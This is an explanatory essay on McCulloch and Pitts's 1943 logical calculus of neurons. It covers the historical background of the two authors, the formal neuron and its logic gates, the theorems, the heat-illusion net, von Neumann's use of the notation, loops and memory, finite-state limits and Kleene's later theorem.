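# McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 Neuron and the Claim That a Neural Net Contains All of Psychology

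## Nerve cells, logic and the two authors

In 1943, the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, a largely self-taught logician of about twenty, published *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They described the nerve cell as a unit that either fires or stays silent, worked out what nets of such units can do, and concluded that for psychology "specification of the net would contribute all that could be achieved in that field." By a specification they meant a full statement of the cells, the connections between them and the excitation each cell needs before it fires. The claim still matters because researchers can now test it. They have mapped every nerve cell and connection in a few small animals, and they can read every connection strength in an artificial network. If McCulloch and Pitts were right, descriptions this complete should already contain whatever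 psychologists could hope to learn about the animal or the machine.

### The nerve cell as physiologists saw it in 1943

A nerve cell, or neuron, has a cell body and a long fibre, the axon, which carries brief electrical disturbances called impulses to other cells. The axon of one neuron meets the body of another at a synapse. McCulloch and Pitts began with a short review of the physiology, and parts of their model's design follow from its figures. Impulses travel at less than one metre per second in thin axons and at more than 150 in thick ones, but thin axons are usually short, so the authors judged that travel time made little difference to when an impulse arrives. The delay that mattered was at the synapse, where more than half a millisecond passes before the receiving cell sends out its own impulse.

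Excitation pushes a neuron towards firing, and the neuron's threshold is the amount of excitation it needs to fire. Nobody had seen a single synapse fire a neuron. Impulses had to reach enough neighbouring synapses within less than a quarter of a millisecond. Inhibition occurs when activity in one group of neurons stops or prevents activity in another. Until shortly before 1943, physiologists could explain this without any special inhibiting synapse, by supposing that the first group had raised the thresholds of intermediate neurons whose help the second group needed. Then experimenters found inhibition that took less than a millisecond. Crossing two synapses in a row would take longer, so McCulloch and Pitts accepted that some synapses must inhibit the receiving neuron directly.

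The all-or-none law predates McCulloch and Pitts's paper. Abraham (2002), in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, credits it to experiments in the first quarter of the twentieth century, above all those of the British physiologists Keith Lucas, Edgar Adrian and Charles Sherrington. Under this law, a neuron produces an impulse only when a stimulus exceeds its threshold, and a stronger stimulus does not produce a larger impulse. McCulloch and Pitts inferred that one impulse differs from another only in when and where it occurs. They simplified these facts into the five assumptions of their model.

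### Propositions and networks

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the door is open". Logicians build longer propositions from shorter ones with a few connecting words. "A AND B" is true only when both parts are true. "A OR B" is true when at least one part is true. "NOT A" is true when A is false. The truth of the whole depends only on the truth of the parts, so one can calculate with propositions much as with numbers. In the nineteenth century, the mathematician George Boole set out an algebra for doing so.

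"Neuron 1 fires now" is a proposition, and under the all-or-none law it is either true or false. Suppose a third neuron receives one connection from neuron 1 and one from neuron 2. If it needs both impulses at once, it fires when neuron 1 AND neuron 2 fired a moment earlier. If one impulse is enough, the AND becomes an OR. An inhibiting connection acts as NOT.

A present-day artificial network is a set of simple units that a computer simulates. Each unit multiplies every number it receives from other units by a weight, the strength of that connection, then adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. A positive weight excites the unit and a negative one inhibits it. Training sets the weights. The computer runs the network on an example, compares the result with the desired one, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. McCulloch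 and Pitts had no such procedure and designed each connection themselves. Dehghani (2026) points out in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* that proving that a circuit exists gives no method for finding it from examples.

### McCulloch's search for a logic of the nervous system

McCulloch (1898–1969) studied philosophy before he turned to the nervous system. As a student in 1917, he told a teacher that he wanted to find out what numbers are, and what human beings are that they can know them. Abraham lists his degrees as philosophy and psychology at Yale (1921), psychology at Columbia (1923) and medicine at Columbia (1927). He then worked in neurology at Bellevue Hospital in New York and, from 1932, in psychiatry at Rockland State Hospital. At Rockland he met Eilhard von Domarus, a philosophically trained psychiatrist who studied the logic of schizophrenic thinking.

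McCulloch spent years tracing connections in monkeys' brains before he wrote about theoretical nerve nets. From 1934 he worked at Yale with the Dutch physiologist J. G. Dusser de Barenne. They put strychnine, a poison that excites nerve cells, on a small patch of a monkey's cortex and recorded where else electrical spikes appeared. Sometimes treating region A produced spikes in region B, but treating B produced none in A, which showed that the connections ran from A to B.

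McCulloch was also working on logic during this period. By his own account, he began in 1920 with a logic of verbs, turned to propositions in 1923, and looked for the smallest possible mental event, which he named the psychon. Around 1929 it struck him that the impulses of single neurons might be such events. Then he got stuck on loops. If neuron A excites B and B excites A, an impulse in A appears to be among its own causes. In *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics*, he explains that he did not yet have the notion of delay, which solves the problem because an impulse in A then helps to cause a different, later impulse in A.

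Most of this story rests on essays that McCulloch wrote decades afterwards. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, knows of no papers from the 1920s to check it against, and notes that McCulloch gave inconsistent dates. Jack Cowan, a theoretical neuroscientist, included "teller of tall tales" in a list of McCulloch's occupations. Letters from the period are better evidence. In June 1942 McCulloch wrote that outgoing impulses are related to incoming ones as logical consequences are to their premises. In another letter, from about February 1943, he wrote that before his talks at Yale with the biologist Joseph Woodger and the logician Frederic Fitch, he had merely borrowed the notation of *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics, to keep track of what nets were doing. This is evidence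 that he wrote nets in logical symbols early on, but not that he had a finished theory in 1929.

### Pitts, Carnap and Rashevsky's group

The record for Pitts (1923–1969) is thinner still. Kay (2001), in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, observes that he left no paper trail and destroyed much of his work in the late 1950s. The best-known stories about him come from his friend Jerome Lettvin, whose accounts differ. In *Warren and Walter*, Lettvin says that Pitts, aged twelve, fled from bullies into a public library, picked up *Principia Mathematica* and spent a week of opening hours reading all three volumes. In an interview that Abraham quotes, Lettvin says that Pitts stayed for three days, through closing time, and then wrote to Russell about problems in the first volume, and that Russell replied by inviting him to England. Something like this may have happened, but the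 details are unreliable.

It is better established that Pitts left home at about fifteen, attended classes at the University of Chicago without enrolling, and studied logic there with Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who built formal languages with exact rules. The 1943 paper supports the link to Carnap, since McCulloch and Pitts wrote its theorems in a notation adapted from his *The Logical Syntax of Language*.

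Pitts also joined the group around Nicolas Rashevsky, a Ukrainian-born physicist who wanted mathematical biology to relate to experimental biology as mathematical physics does to experimental physics. Rashevsky started with idealised systems simple enough to describe with equations and planned to make them more realistic gradually. Not every physiologist was impressed. In one story that Abraham repeats, the chairman of physiology walked into Rashevsky's office, saw a desk, a chair and a man with a pencil, and asked where the apparatus was. In 1939 Rashevsky arranged for a journal of his own, the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*, where McCulloch and Pitts later published their paper.

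Rashevsky accepted the all-or-none law, but he modelled the frequency of impulses in a fibre rather than single impulses. According to Piccinini, he derived this frequency from two other quantities, an exciting effect *e* and an inhibiting effect *i* of the incoming fibres. He used differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rate of change, and varied the arrangement of the fibres to see what behaviour resulted. In this way he proposed mechanisms for conditioned reflexes, for telling larger from smaller, and even for "rational learning and thinking".

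His colleague Alston Householder took up networks with loops in 1941. Householder assumed that a fibre under constant stimulation settles to a steady level of activity that depends linearly on the stimulus, and asked what steady patterns a network of a given structure could hold. In three papers of 1942 and 1943, Pitts generalised this by asking how a network reaches a steady state and whether it stays there after a disturbance. Two ideas in those papers reappear in his work with McCulloch. Pitts assumed that a signal takes the same time to pass along every fibre of a circuit and across the next synapse, and he used that time as his unit. He also posed what he called the inverse network problem, which is to construct a network that produces a given pattern of activity.

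### Who contributed what

McCulloch moved to the University of Illinois in Chicago in September 1941 and presented his ideas at Rashevsky's seminar, where he met Pitts. Lettvin, by then a medical student, writes that he introduced them. Accounts differ on whether they met late in 1941 or early in 1942. Pitts soon moved in with McCulloch's family, and the two men worked on the paper until 1943.

McCulloch credited Pitts with the mathematics. The treatment of loops depended on modular arithmetic, which McCulloch says he knew nothing about, and the exact terminology was Carnap's, which Pitts had learned from Carnap in person. McCulloch tended to embellish his stories, but he had no reason to invent this one, so it deserves more trust than most of his memories. Aizawa (2012), in *Warren McCulloch's Turn to Cybernetics*, reaches much the same view, that the ideas about psychons and circular causes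 were McCulloch's and Pitts made them clear and rigorous.

It is harder to tell whose idea it was to use logic. Piccinini thinks it was probably McCulloch's, because in their published work neither Pitts, writing alone, nor anyone else in Rashevsky's group had described networks of neurons in the language of logic or computation before McCulloch arrived. Lettvin recalled that Pitts had come to see the brain as a logical machine before the two men met, but Piccinini found no independent evidence for this. Lettvin was also wrong to say that neither author knew Alan Turing's paper on computation at the time, since McCulloch and Pitts refer by name to the Turing machine and to Turing's definition of computability. Still, a handful of technical papers cannot show what Pitts was thinking in private, so Piccinini's conclusion is only probable. Lettvin, who helped draw the figures, admits that he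 does not know who contributed what.

### What was new in 1943

Rashevsky, Householder and Pitts himself had worked on the mathematics of neural networks before this paper, as both Piccinini and Kay point out, though many writers date neural network research from it. Lettvin goes further than most and calls the calculus the first theory to get something like a mental process out of something like a nervous mechanism, but Rashevsky had already attempted that in his 1938 book. The reference list may have contributed to the mistake, because McCulloch and Pitts cite only three works, all on logic, and leave out Rashevsky, Householder and Pitts's own earlier papers.

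The new step was to replace differential equations with logic. If every event in a net falls into one of a series of equal time steps, logic can state which combinations of earlier impulses would cause each impulse, without referring to frequencies. Abraham notes that Claude Shannon had shown in 1938 that the same logic describes electrical switching circuits, but Shannon's subject was communications engineering. McCulloch and Pitts independently applied this logic to nerve cells to explain thought.

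They also drew on the British mathematician Alan Turing's notion of computation. In a 1936 paper, Turing had imagined a machine that follows a fixed table of rules as it reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. He argued that such machines can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following definite rules. McCulloch and Pitts compared their nets with these machines in one short passage at the end of the technical part of their paper. Piccinini identifies this passage as the first known published link between the mathematical theory of computation and a theory of the brain. Turing's own remarks about the brain as a digital machine came later. The psychologist Kenneth Craik published a theory of mind and brain at about the same time as McCulloch and Pitts, but he used the idea of computation only informally.

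Olshausen and Hillar, in *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*, make the defensible claim that McCulloch and Pitts were the first to build a computational theory of mind out of neurons, in 1943. Others had already speculated that thinking is a kind of computation.

Rashevsky defended the use of logic in biology and published McCulloch and Pitts's paper. In the same year, the two wrote a short note with Herbert Landahl, one of Rashevsky's first students, proposing a way to define Rashevsky's quantities *e* and *i* in terms of their own theory. Rashevsky eventually came to think that logic was the better tool for describing how neurons act on one another. Many later mathematically minded neuroscientists disagreed and went back to differential equations.

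## The formal neuron and how it computes

McCulloch and Pitts replaced the nerve cell with a much simpler object, the formal neuron. They left out nearly everything a physiologist would want to know about a real cell, and they did so on purpose. In a remark that Piccinini quotes, McCulloch wrote that formal neurons "were deliberately as impoverished as possible". Five assumptions define the unit and the nets it forms:

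1. A neuron either fires or does not fire.
2. To fire, a neuron needs a certain fixed number of active exciting synapses within the same very short period. The number does not depend on what the neuron did earlier or on where the synapses sit on it.
3. The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
4. A single active inhibiting synapse prevents the neuron from firing at that time.
5. The structure of the net does not change.

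McCulloch and Pitts knew that learning changes real nets and that experiments had not settled whether inhibition is absolute, but they argued that neither point affects what nets can do.

The assumption about delay matters most to the mathematics. If every synapse adds the same delay and nothing else adds any, all the neurons in a net change state together in equal steps, or ticks, and what happens at one tick depends only on the tick before. Piccinini calls this assumption crucial to the move from differential equations to logic.

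### The firing rule

Write 1 for a neuron that fires at a given tick and 0 for one that stays silent. Let e₁ to eₙ be the neurons with exciting connections to a unit x, let h₁ to hₘ be the neurons with inhibiting connections to it, and let θ be its threshold. Dehghani puts the rule in a form equivalent to this one:

x(t+1) = [e₁(t) + … + eₙ(t) ≥ θ] × [1 − h₁(t)] × … × [1 − hₘ(t)]

The first bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Each of the other brackets equals 0 if its inhibiting neuron is active and 1 otherwise, and a single 0 makes the whole product 0. So the unit fires at tick t+1 exactly when enough exciting inputs and no inhibiting inputs were active at tick t.

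McCulloch and Pitts stated the rule without this arithmetic. They considered every group of exciting inputs large enough to fire the unit. The unit fires if all the members of at least one such group fired a tick earlier and no inhibiting neuron did. Take a unit with exciting inputs a, b and c, an inhibiting input d and a threshold of two. Any two of the exciting inputs are enough, so:

x(t+1) = {[a(t) AND b(t)] OR [a(t) AND c(t)] OR [b(t) AND c(t)]} AND NOT d(t)

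The translated rule uses only logical connectives, with no counting. Every formal neuron can be translated this way, because a finite number of inputs can form only a finite number of groups.

The 1943 paper uses a slightly different convention, in which the excitation must exceed the threshold, so a unit that needs two inputs has a threshold of one. In the paper's diagrams, every unit needs two active endings to fire, and a neuron that must fire another by itself has two endings on that neuron.

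### Vetoes and weights

Later writers often replace this rule with a weighted threshold unit, which fires when w₁x₁(t) + … + wₙxₙ(t) ≥ θ. Each w is the weight of the connection from the corresponding input x. Inhibition becomes a negative weight, so enough excitation can overcome it. Dehghani warns that this rewriting easily hides the original veto.

The unit with inputs a, b, c and d shows the difference. In a weighted version, the three exciting inputs each have a weight of 1, d has a weight of −1, and the threshold is still two. When all four inputs are active, the sum is 3 − 1 = 2 and the weighted unit fires, but the 1943 unit stays silent because d is active. Changing d's weight to −2 would keep the weighted unit silent too, since the sum could then reach only 1 when d is active. A weighted unit can therefore copy any formal neuron, provided each negative weight is large enough to keep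 the sum below the threshold even when every exciting input is active.

The 1943 neuron already had a sort of positive whole-number weight, since one neuron could have several exciting synapses on another and each counted towards the threshold. The weighted unit also allows fractional weights and inhibition that only subtracts from the total. McCulloch and Pitts considered subtractive inhibition too, and proved that nets with either kind of inhibition can do the same things, though perhaps not in the same time.

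### Units as logic gates

A few choices of connection and threshold give the basic logical functions:

| Function | Exciting inputs | Inhibiting inputs | Threshold | The unit fires at t+1 if, at t, |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | a, b | none | 2 | a and b both fired |
| OR | a, b | none | 1 | at least one of them fired |
| AND NOT | a | b | 1 | a fired and b did not |
| NOT | q, which always fires | a | 1 | a did not fire |

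McCulloch and Pitts drew nets for AND, OR, AND NOT, and a plain delay, in which one neuron makes another fire one tick later. They drew no net for NOT alone. A neuron needs excitation to fire, so the silence of an input a is not enough to make it fire. Dehghani's NOT unit therefore has another input, q, which is always active and makes the unit fire at every tick unless a inhibits it.

One unit cannot do everything, however. Consider XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when one input or the other is active but not both. Even a weighted unit, whose weights may take any value, cannot compute it. With weights w₁ and w₂ for inputs a and b, the unit would have to satisfy four inequalities:

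- Neither input is active and the unit stays silent: 0 < θ
- Only a is active and the unit fires: w₁ ≥ θ
- Only b is active and the unit fires: w₂ ≥ θ
- Both are active and the unit stays silent: w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is greater than θ, so w₁ + w₂ must also be greater than θ, which contradicts the last inequality. A constantly active input would not help, because its weight only shifts the threshold. A formal neuron of the 1943 kind cannot succeed either, because a suitable weighted unit could compute the same function.

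The same result can be shown by plotting the four cases as the corners of a square. A weighted unit divides the plane with a straight line and fires for the points on one side. The two cases in which XOR is true lie at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the other two. Mathematicians therefore say that XOR is not linearly separable.

Two stages are enough to compute XOR, because XOR is the same as (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b). Inputs a and b each feed both an OR unit and an AND unit. The OR unit excites an output unit, and the AND unit inhibits it. If a and b both fire at tick 0, the OR and AND units both fire at tick 1, and the AND unit's inhibition keeps the output unit from firing at tick 2. If only a fires at tick 0, only the OR unit fires at tick 1, and the output unit fires at tick 2.

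Running a and b straight to the output unit would save a neuron, but the net would fail. When both inputs fired at tick 0, their excitation would fire the output at tick 1, one tick before the inhibitory signal from the AND unit arrived. Branches that meet again must take the same amount of time, and Dehghani notes that extra relay units can lengthen the shorter one. Ordinary logical formulas don't have this constraint because they don't involve time.

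The method extends beyond XOR. A unit that should fire only after five input neurons show the pattern 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 needs excitatory connections from the three neurons marked 1, inhibitory connections from the two marked 0, and a threshold of three. An OR unit connected to several such recognisers fires after any pattern on a chosen list. So two layers can realize any table that assigns an output of 0 or 1 to each input pattern, as long as the output for complete silence is 0. The construction can be wasteful because it needs one recogniser for each pattern on the list. Twenty inputs have 2²⁰ patterns, a little over a million, and the list might contain most of them. Dehghani therefore treats the construction as a proof that a net exists, but not necessarily a small one.

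### From nets to formulas and back

McCulloch and Pitts set out to calculate what any given net does, and to find a net that behaves in a specified way, if one exists. The second problem was Pitts's inverse network problem again, but the specification was now an exact pattern of impulses.

McCulloch and Pitts solve a net by writing a formula for each neuron that receives connections, specifying when it fires in terms of the input neurons alone. Input neurons are those that receive no connections from other neurons in the net. For nets without loops, the formulas belong to a class that the paper calls temporal propositional expressions. The simplest specify only that a certain input neuron fires at time t. All others are built from these by joining two formulas with OR, AND or AND NOT, or by moving a formula back by one tick, any number of times.

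**Theorem I** states that one can solve every net without loops by means of such formulas. The proof is a procedure. Write down the firing rule for each neuron, then replace the name of any neuron that is not an input with the formula for that neuron, one tick earlier. In the XOR net, the output fires at t if the OR unit fired at t−1 and the AND unit did not. Replacing both units gives:

output(t) = [a(t−2) OR b(t−2)] AND NOT [a(t−2) AND b(t−2)]

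In a net without loops, replacing each neuron's name with its formula eventually leaves only inputs. If the net has a loop, a neuron's name could keep reappearing in its own formula, so such nets need a different treatment.

Theorem II states the converse, that for every temporal propositional expression there is a net without loops that realizes it. McCulloch and Pitts built the net from the formula's innermost brackets outward, making a small net for each operation and feeding its output into the net for the next operation out. The result may arrive a fixed number of ticks late, since each unit takes a tick and some branches need relays. They therefore counted a formula as realizable if some net computes it after a constant delay.

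McCulloch and Pitts also remarked that an unlimited number of differently connected nets realize the same formula. For example, the net with an OR unit and an AND unit computes XOR, but so does a net with a unit for "a AND NOT b", a unit for "b AND NOT a" and an OR unit that combines them. Both nets take two ticks and give the same output in every case, so someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could not tell them apart.

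**Theorem III** identifies the formulas that fall outside the class. It covers any statement about which inputs fired at given numbers of ticks in the past, built with any of the usual connectives, including a free-standing NOT, "if … then" and "if and only if". Such a statement is a temporal propositional expression exactly when it would be false if none of those inputs had fired. "NOT a" fails this test, and so does "if a fired, then b fired", because logicians count such a conditional as true whenever a did not fire. "a fired if and only if b fired" also fails, but its opposite, XOR, passes.

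The limit holds because joining two false statements with OR, AND or AND NOT produces another false statement, and moving a statement back in time does not alter this. So no formula of the permitted kind can be true when all its ingredients are false. Conversely, one can rewrite any statement that passes the test as a list of patterns joined by OR, each containing at least one input that fired. AND NOT can then join the negated inputs in a pattern to one that fired. For instance, "a AND NOT b AND NOT c" becomes "a AND NOT (b OR c)", which the class permits.

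The theorem's restriction arises because formal neurons have no activity of their own, so a loop-free net falls silent once it has received no input for long enough. The restriction is mild in practice, because a constantly active input q removes it. "NOT a" becomes "q AND NOT a", which is false when q is also silent. A loop can supply this constant activity, since an impulse can circulate in it indefinitely. The theorems also exclude statements that reach back without limit, such as "a has fired at some time in the past", which require loops.

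### The heat illusion

To show the method at work, McCulloch and Pitts designed a net for an illusion of the skin. As they describe it, a cold object that touches the skin for a moment produces a sensation of heat. If the contact lasts longer, the person feels only cold, without any warmth beforehand. Physiologists knew that heat affects one kind of receptor and cold another. The net therefore has a warm receptor and a cold receptor as inputs, and one neuron each for the sensations of heat and cold. For simplicity, the authors supposed that cold must last two ticks to feel cold, and wrote their requirements as follows:

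heat(t) = warm(t−1) OR [cold(t−3) AND NOT cold(t−2)]

cold sensation(t) = cold(t−2) AND cold(t−1)

On the right-hand sides, "warm" and "cold" stand for the firing of the receptors. Both formulas are false when no receptor has fired, so Theorem III guarantees a net for them. Two more neurons complete the net. One is a relay that repeats the cold receptor's signal one tick later. The other, which might be called a stop detector, fires when the relay was active and the cold receptor was not, meaning the cold has just ended. The table gives the ticks at which each neuron fires when the warm receptor never fires.

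| Neuron | Condition for firing at t | Cold at tick 0 only | Cold at ticks 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold receptor | input | 0 | 0, 1 |
| Relay | cold(t−1) | 1 | 1, 2 |
| Stop detector | relay(t−1) AND NOT cold(t−1) | 2 | 3 |
| Cold sensation | relay(t−1) AND cold(t−1) | never | 2 |
| Heat sensation | warm(t−1) OR stop(t−1) | 3 | 4 |

With the one-tick stimulus, the cold receptor has stopped firing by the time the relay fires at tick 1. The cold-sensation neuron needs input from both at once, so it never fires. The stop detector fires at tick 2 and the heat neuron at tick 3. The illusion is that the net signals heat although nothing warm has touched the skin.

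With the two-tick stimulus, the relay and the receptor are both active at tick 1. The receptor inhibits the stop detector, and the cold-sensation neuron fires at tick 2 with no heat signal before it, as the description requires. But at tick 2 the relay fires again while the receptor is silent, so the stop detector fires at tick 3 and the heat neuron at tick 4. This agrees with the formula, in which heat(4) requires cold at tick 1 and no cold at tick 2, both of which hold.

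So the net signals heat after the longer cold ends. McCulloch and Pitts don't describe this effect and say the longer contact feels only cold. Piccinini's summary of the net omits it too. Longer stimuli give the same result. If the cold lasts from tick 0 to tick 4, the cold-sensation neuron fires from tick 2 to tick 5, and the heat neuron fires at tick 7. The formula for heat requires that the cold has stopped, but not that it was brief.

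Adding "AND NOT cold(t−4)" inside the square brackets fixes the formula, so that cold produces the heat signal only if it lasted a single tick. The net needs only one more relay, which repeats the first relay's signal and inhibits the stop detector. The slip does not affect the theorems, which guarantee a net for any formula one writes down but don't guarantee that the formula describes the experience correctly.

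McCulloch and Pitts concluded from the example that the match between perception and the outside world depends on the structure of the net between them. They did not claim to have found the circuit responsible, and they pointed out that other assumptions about the receptors would lead to different nets with the same illusion. Piccinini rightly reads their proposal as a possible mechanism, not the actual one. The timing alone would rule out a literal reading. At a little more than half a millisecond per synapse, two ticks last roughly a millisecond, far shorter than an ordinary touch. A realistic version would need much longer chains of relays or some other way of measuring time.

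### Von Neumann's computer

The nets soon proved useful to people who wanted to build machines. In *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1945) described a planned electronic computer that would keep its instructions in the same memory as its data. The only publication he cited was McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper.

A digital computer needs elements with two or more distinct states, and von Neumann observed that nerve cells meet this requirement. Following McCulloch and Pitts, he ignored the more complicated features of real neurons, though he found it convenient to use some units with thresholds of two or three. He wrote that telegraph relays or vacuum tubes could imitate such units. He favoured tubes because they could react in about a microsecond, compared with about a millisecond for a human neuron and ten milliseconds or more for an ordinary relay.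 He presumed that the nervous system has no common clock, but engineers could build one into a machine, so that the equal time steps that had been an idealisation in physiology would become a feature of the design.

Two-valued elements also made binary arithmetic the natural choice, since it uses only the digits 0 and 1. Adding two binary digits requires XOR for the sum digit and AND for the carry, because 1 + 1 is 10 in binary. The two-stage XOR net already computes both. Its AND unit produces the carry one tick before the output unit produces the sum, so a relay would have to delay the carry by one tick.

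The historian William Aspray, introducing a reprint of von Neumann's report, explains that the notation let von Neumann set out the logical function of each part of the computer without first deciding which components would perform it. The historians Haigh and Priestley, in a column in Communications of the ACM, describe lecture notes from later in 1945 in which he did the same for a wider audience. Under the title "The Logic of Pitts", he drew a chain of neurons that served as a memory, a binary adder and a counter, and he gave neuron nets more than twice the space he gave Turing's machines.

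Not everyone found the neuron notation helpful. Calvin Mooers, a mathematician in a Navy computer project, recalled that von Neumann launched into it at an early meeting and that the team was not ready for it. They would have coped better with the language of electronics. According to the account in *Alan Turing*, Harry Huskey, the engineer who later drew up the first detailed hardware designs for the EDVAC, said the information in the report did not help him in that work. Haigh and Priestley conclude that the notation was a convenient way to describe digital logic and not a source of the computer's architecture. That seems right, since the 1943 paper contains nothing about storing a program or fetching instructions from memory.

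The notation spread among computer designers. Piccinini, citing Andrew Hodges's biography, reports that Turing was using von Neumann's version of it by 1946. Piccinini also traces to McCulloch and Pitts the central technique of modern logic design, combining a few primitive gates into a circuit for any required function. Shannon's 1938 work on switching circuits was another source, and after it designers would probably have arrived at logic gates without the formal neuron. But many of them met the neuron version first, through von Neumann's report.

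## Loops, memory and the limits of a finite net

Only a net with a loop can remember an input for longer than a fixed number of ticks.

### How a loop stores the past

The smallest such net has an input neuron N1 and a unit N2 with a threshold of one. N2 receives excitation from N1 and from itself:

N2(t) = N1(t−1) OR N2(t−1)

Replacing N2(t−1) with its own formula, one tick earlier, gives N1(t−1) OR N1(t−2) OR N2(t−2). N2 keeps reappearing on the right-hand side until the substitution reaches the tick at which the net started:

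N2(t) = N1(t−1) OR N1(t−2) OR … OR N1(0) OR N2(0)

If N2 was silent at tick 0, the last term is false, and N2 fires at t if and only if N1 fired at some earlier time. The loop stores the fact that N1 fired, but not when or how often.

The logician Stephen Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, pointed out that if the past were infinite, N2 might always have been firing without any help from N1. He therefore gave every net a first moment and a stated initial condition. To show why the initial condition matters, he invented robots for a "Tuvian Navy", each built to abandon ship if it smells no rat for three hours and then sees land. When the batteries are connected in harbour, all the robots go overboard three moments later, because a net whose inner neurons are all silent at the start is in the same state as one that has gone three hours without smelling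 a rat.

Kleene also explained why chains of relays could not replace loops. By his estimate, carrying the effect of an event from age ten to age sixty would take a chain of more than a trillion neurons, more than a brain contains.

McCulloch and Pitts used loops to imitate learning. Suppose neuron a cannot fire neuron c until the two have been active together once, but always can afterwards. A net with fixed connections behaves the same way if a loop records the joint firing and lets a's signal reach c only while the loop is active. They did not offer this as an explanation of real learning, which survives sleep, anaesthesia and coma. Dehghani draws the same distinction between memory held in a net's activity and memory held in altered connections.

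Loops can also keep a running tally. Two units, S and H, are enough to track whether the number of pulses from an input p has been odd or even:

S(t) = p(t−1) AND NOT S(t−1) AND NOT H(t−1)

H(t) = [S(t−1) OR H(t−1)] AND NOT p(t−1)

Both start silent. The first pulse fires S. If no pulse follows, the activity passes to H, which then keeps itself going. The next pulse inhibits H, and S cannot fire because one of the two units was active a tick earlier, so both fall silent. The count is odd whenever S or H is firing. With pulses at ticks 0, 2 and 3, the net runs as follows:

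| Tick | p | S | H | Pulses before this tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (even) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (odd) |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (odd) |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 (even) |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 (odd) |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 (odd) |

This net can respond to inputs from any point in the past, but it does so by discarding almost all information about them. Three pulses, for example, have the same effect as thirty-one.

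### Why a finite net must repeat itself

The state of a net at a given tick is the set of units that are firing. Each unit either fires or does not, so a net of N units has at most 2^N states.

If the input is constant, each state determines the next. The net has only 2^N possible states, so during the 2^N + 1 ticks from tick 0 to tick 2^N it must be in the same state at two ticks, r and s, with r the earlier. The same states must follow both ticks, so from tick r onwards the net repeats the same sequence of states every s − r ticks.

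Dehghani gives an example with three units. At each tick x copies y, y copies z, and z fires if x was active and y was not. Starting with x and z active, the states are:

101 → 011 → 110 → 100 → 001 → 010 → 100 → …

The first three states never return. The last three form a cycle, in which a single impulse travels round the net.

This limit on the number of states rules out some simple tasks. For example, no net can read a row of brackets of any length, one per tick, and signal correctly after a fixed delay whether every bracket has a match. There are 2^N + 1 rows made only of opening brackets with lengths from 0 to 2^N, so two of them, of different lengths i and j, must leave the net in the same state. If i closing brackets then follow each row, the net gives the same answer for both. Only the first row is balanced, so one of the answers is wrong.

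Every fixed net fails at some depth of nesting, though a larger net can handle deeper nesting. Forty units already have about a trillion joint states, so the limit need not matter for any text that people write.

Kleene proved a similar limit with a different task. A net must signal, at every tick, whether its input has so far fired at ticks 1, 4, 9, 16 and the other square numbers, and at no others. After a pulse at tick s², the next is due 2s + 1 ticks later, so the silences between pulses keep growing. Eventually a silence is long enough for the net to enter a repeating cycle of states, and in every one of them it signals that the input is correct so far. If the next pulse then fails to arrive, the net stays in the cycle and keeps giving the same signal, even though the input is now wrong.

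### What the 1943 paper says about Turing machines

McCulloch and Pitts claimed that if a net has a tape, scanners that feed its input neurons, and output neurons that can carry out the necessary movements, it can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. They also claimed that without the tape and scanners, a net with loops can compute some but not all of those numbers, and no others. They called both claims "easily shown" and gave no proof.

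The claim about nets with a tape is plausible because a Turing machine's table of rules is finite. For each state and each symbol on the current square of the tape, the table gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and a new state. A net can store the state in loops and work out the table's entry with logic gates. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate any net step by step, since the firing rule is a definite calculation.

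On one reading, the repetition argument supports the claim about nets without a tape. Turing's 1936 machines computed a number by printing its digits without end. A net with constant input eventually repeats its states, so any digits it produces eventually repeat too. Only fractions have such digits, but a Turing machine can also print the digits of √2, which never settle into a repeating pattern. However, McCulloch and Pitts did not say what it means for a net to compute a number, and Piccinini observes that they never explicitly defined the question.

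The 1943 paper does not prove that nets of neurons are universal computers, able to compute anything a Turing machine can, and McCulloch and Pitts expressly said that nets without a tape compute less. Many later writers nevertheless credited them with such a proof. Piccinini quotes an example from 2000, in which the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Idan Segev wrote that McCulloch and Pitts had proved large enough nets "capable of universal computation".

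McCulloch himself helped spread the mistake. In a letter of October 1948 he told a colleague that the paper "shows that such nets can compute any computable number", leaving out the tape. At the Hixon Symposium, a meeting on brain mechanisms that September, he said that he and Pitts had been "treating the brain as a Turing machine" and that simple assumptions were enough to show that a nervous system could compute any computable number.

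The mistake is easy to make because several similar statements are true. Dehghani separates them: nets can realize every finite table of inputs and outputs, a net with outside memory can run any computation, and some large enough net can carry out any given finite stretch of a computation. None of these makes one fixed net a universal computer. In his blog post *The Computational Theory of Cognition*, Piccinini uses the apt phrase "Turing machines without tapes".

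### Kleene's theorem

In August 1951, Kleene worked out what nets with loops can do. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, issued his memorandum that December, and a published version followed in 1956. He adopted the 1943 paper's treatment of loop-free nets but found its part on loops "obscure". McCulloch and Pitts had admitted that this part was sketchy for lack of space and promised a fuller version.

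Kleene also found an apparent counterexample to one of the 1943 formulas. In his net, a unit P fires only if the input has fired at every tick so far and two particular inner neurons were both active at the start. As he understood the formula, knowing whether a single, suitably chosen neuron fired at the start should always be enough to determine whether P fires, but his net requires knowing about both. He allowed that he might have misread the formula, but the example discouraged him from trying to decipher the rest, and he started again from the beginning.

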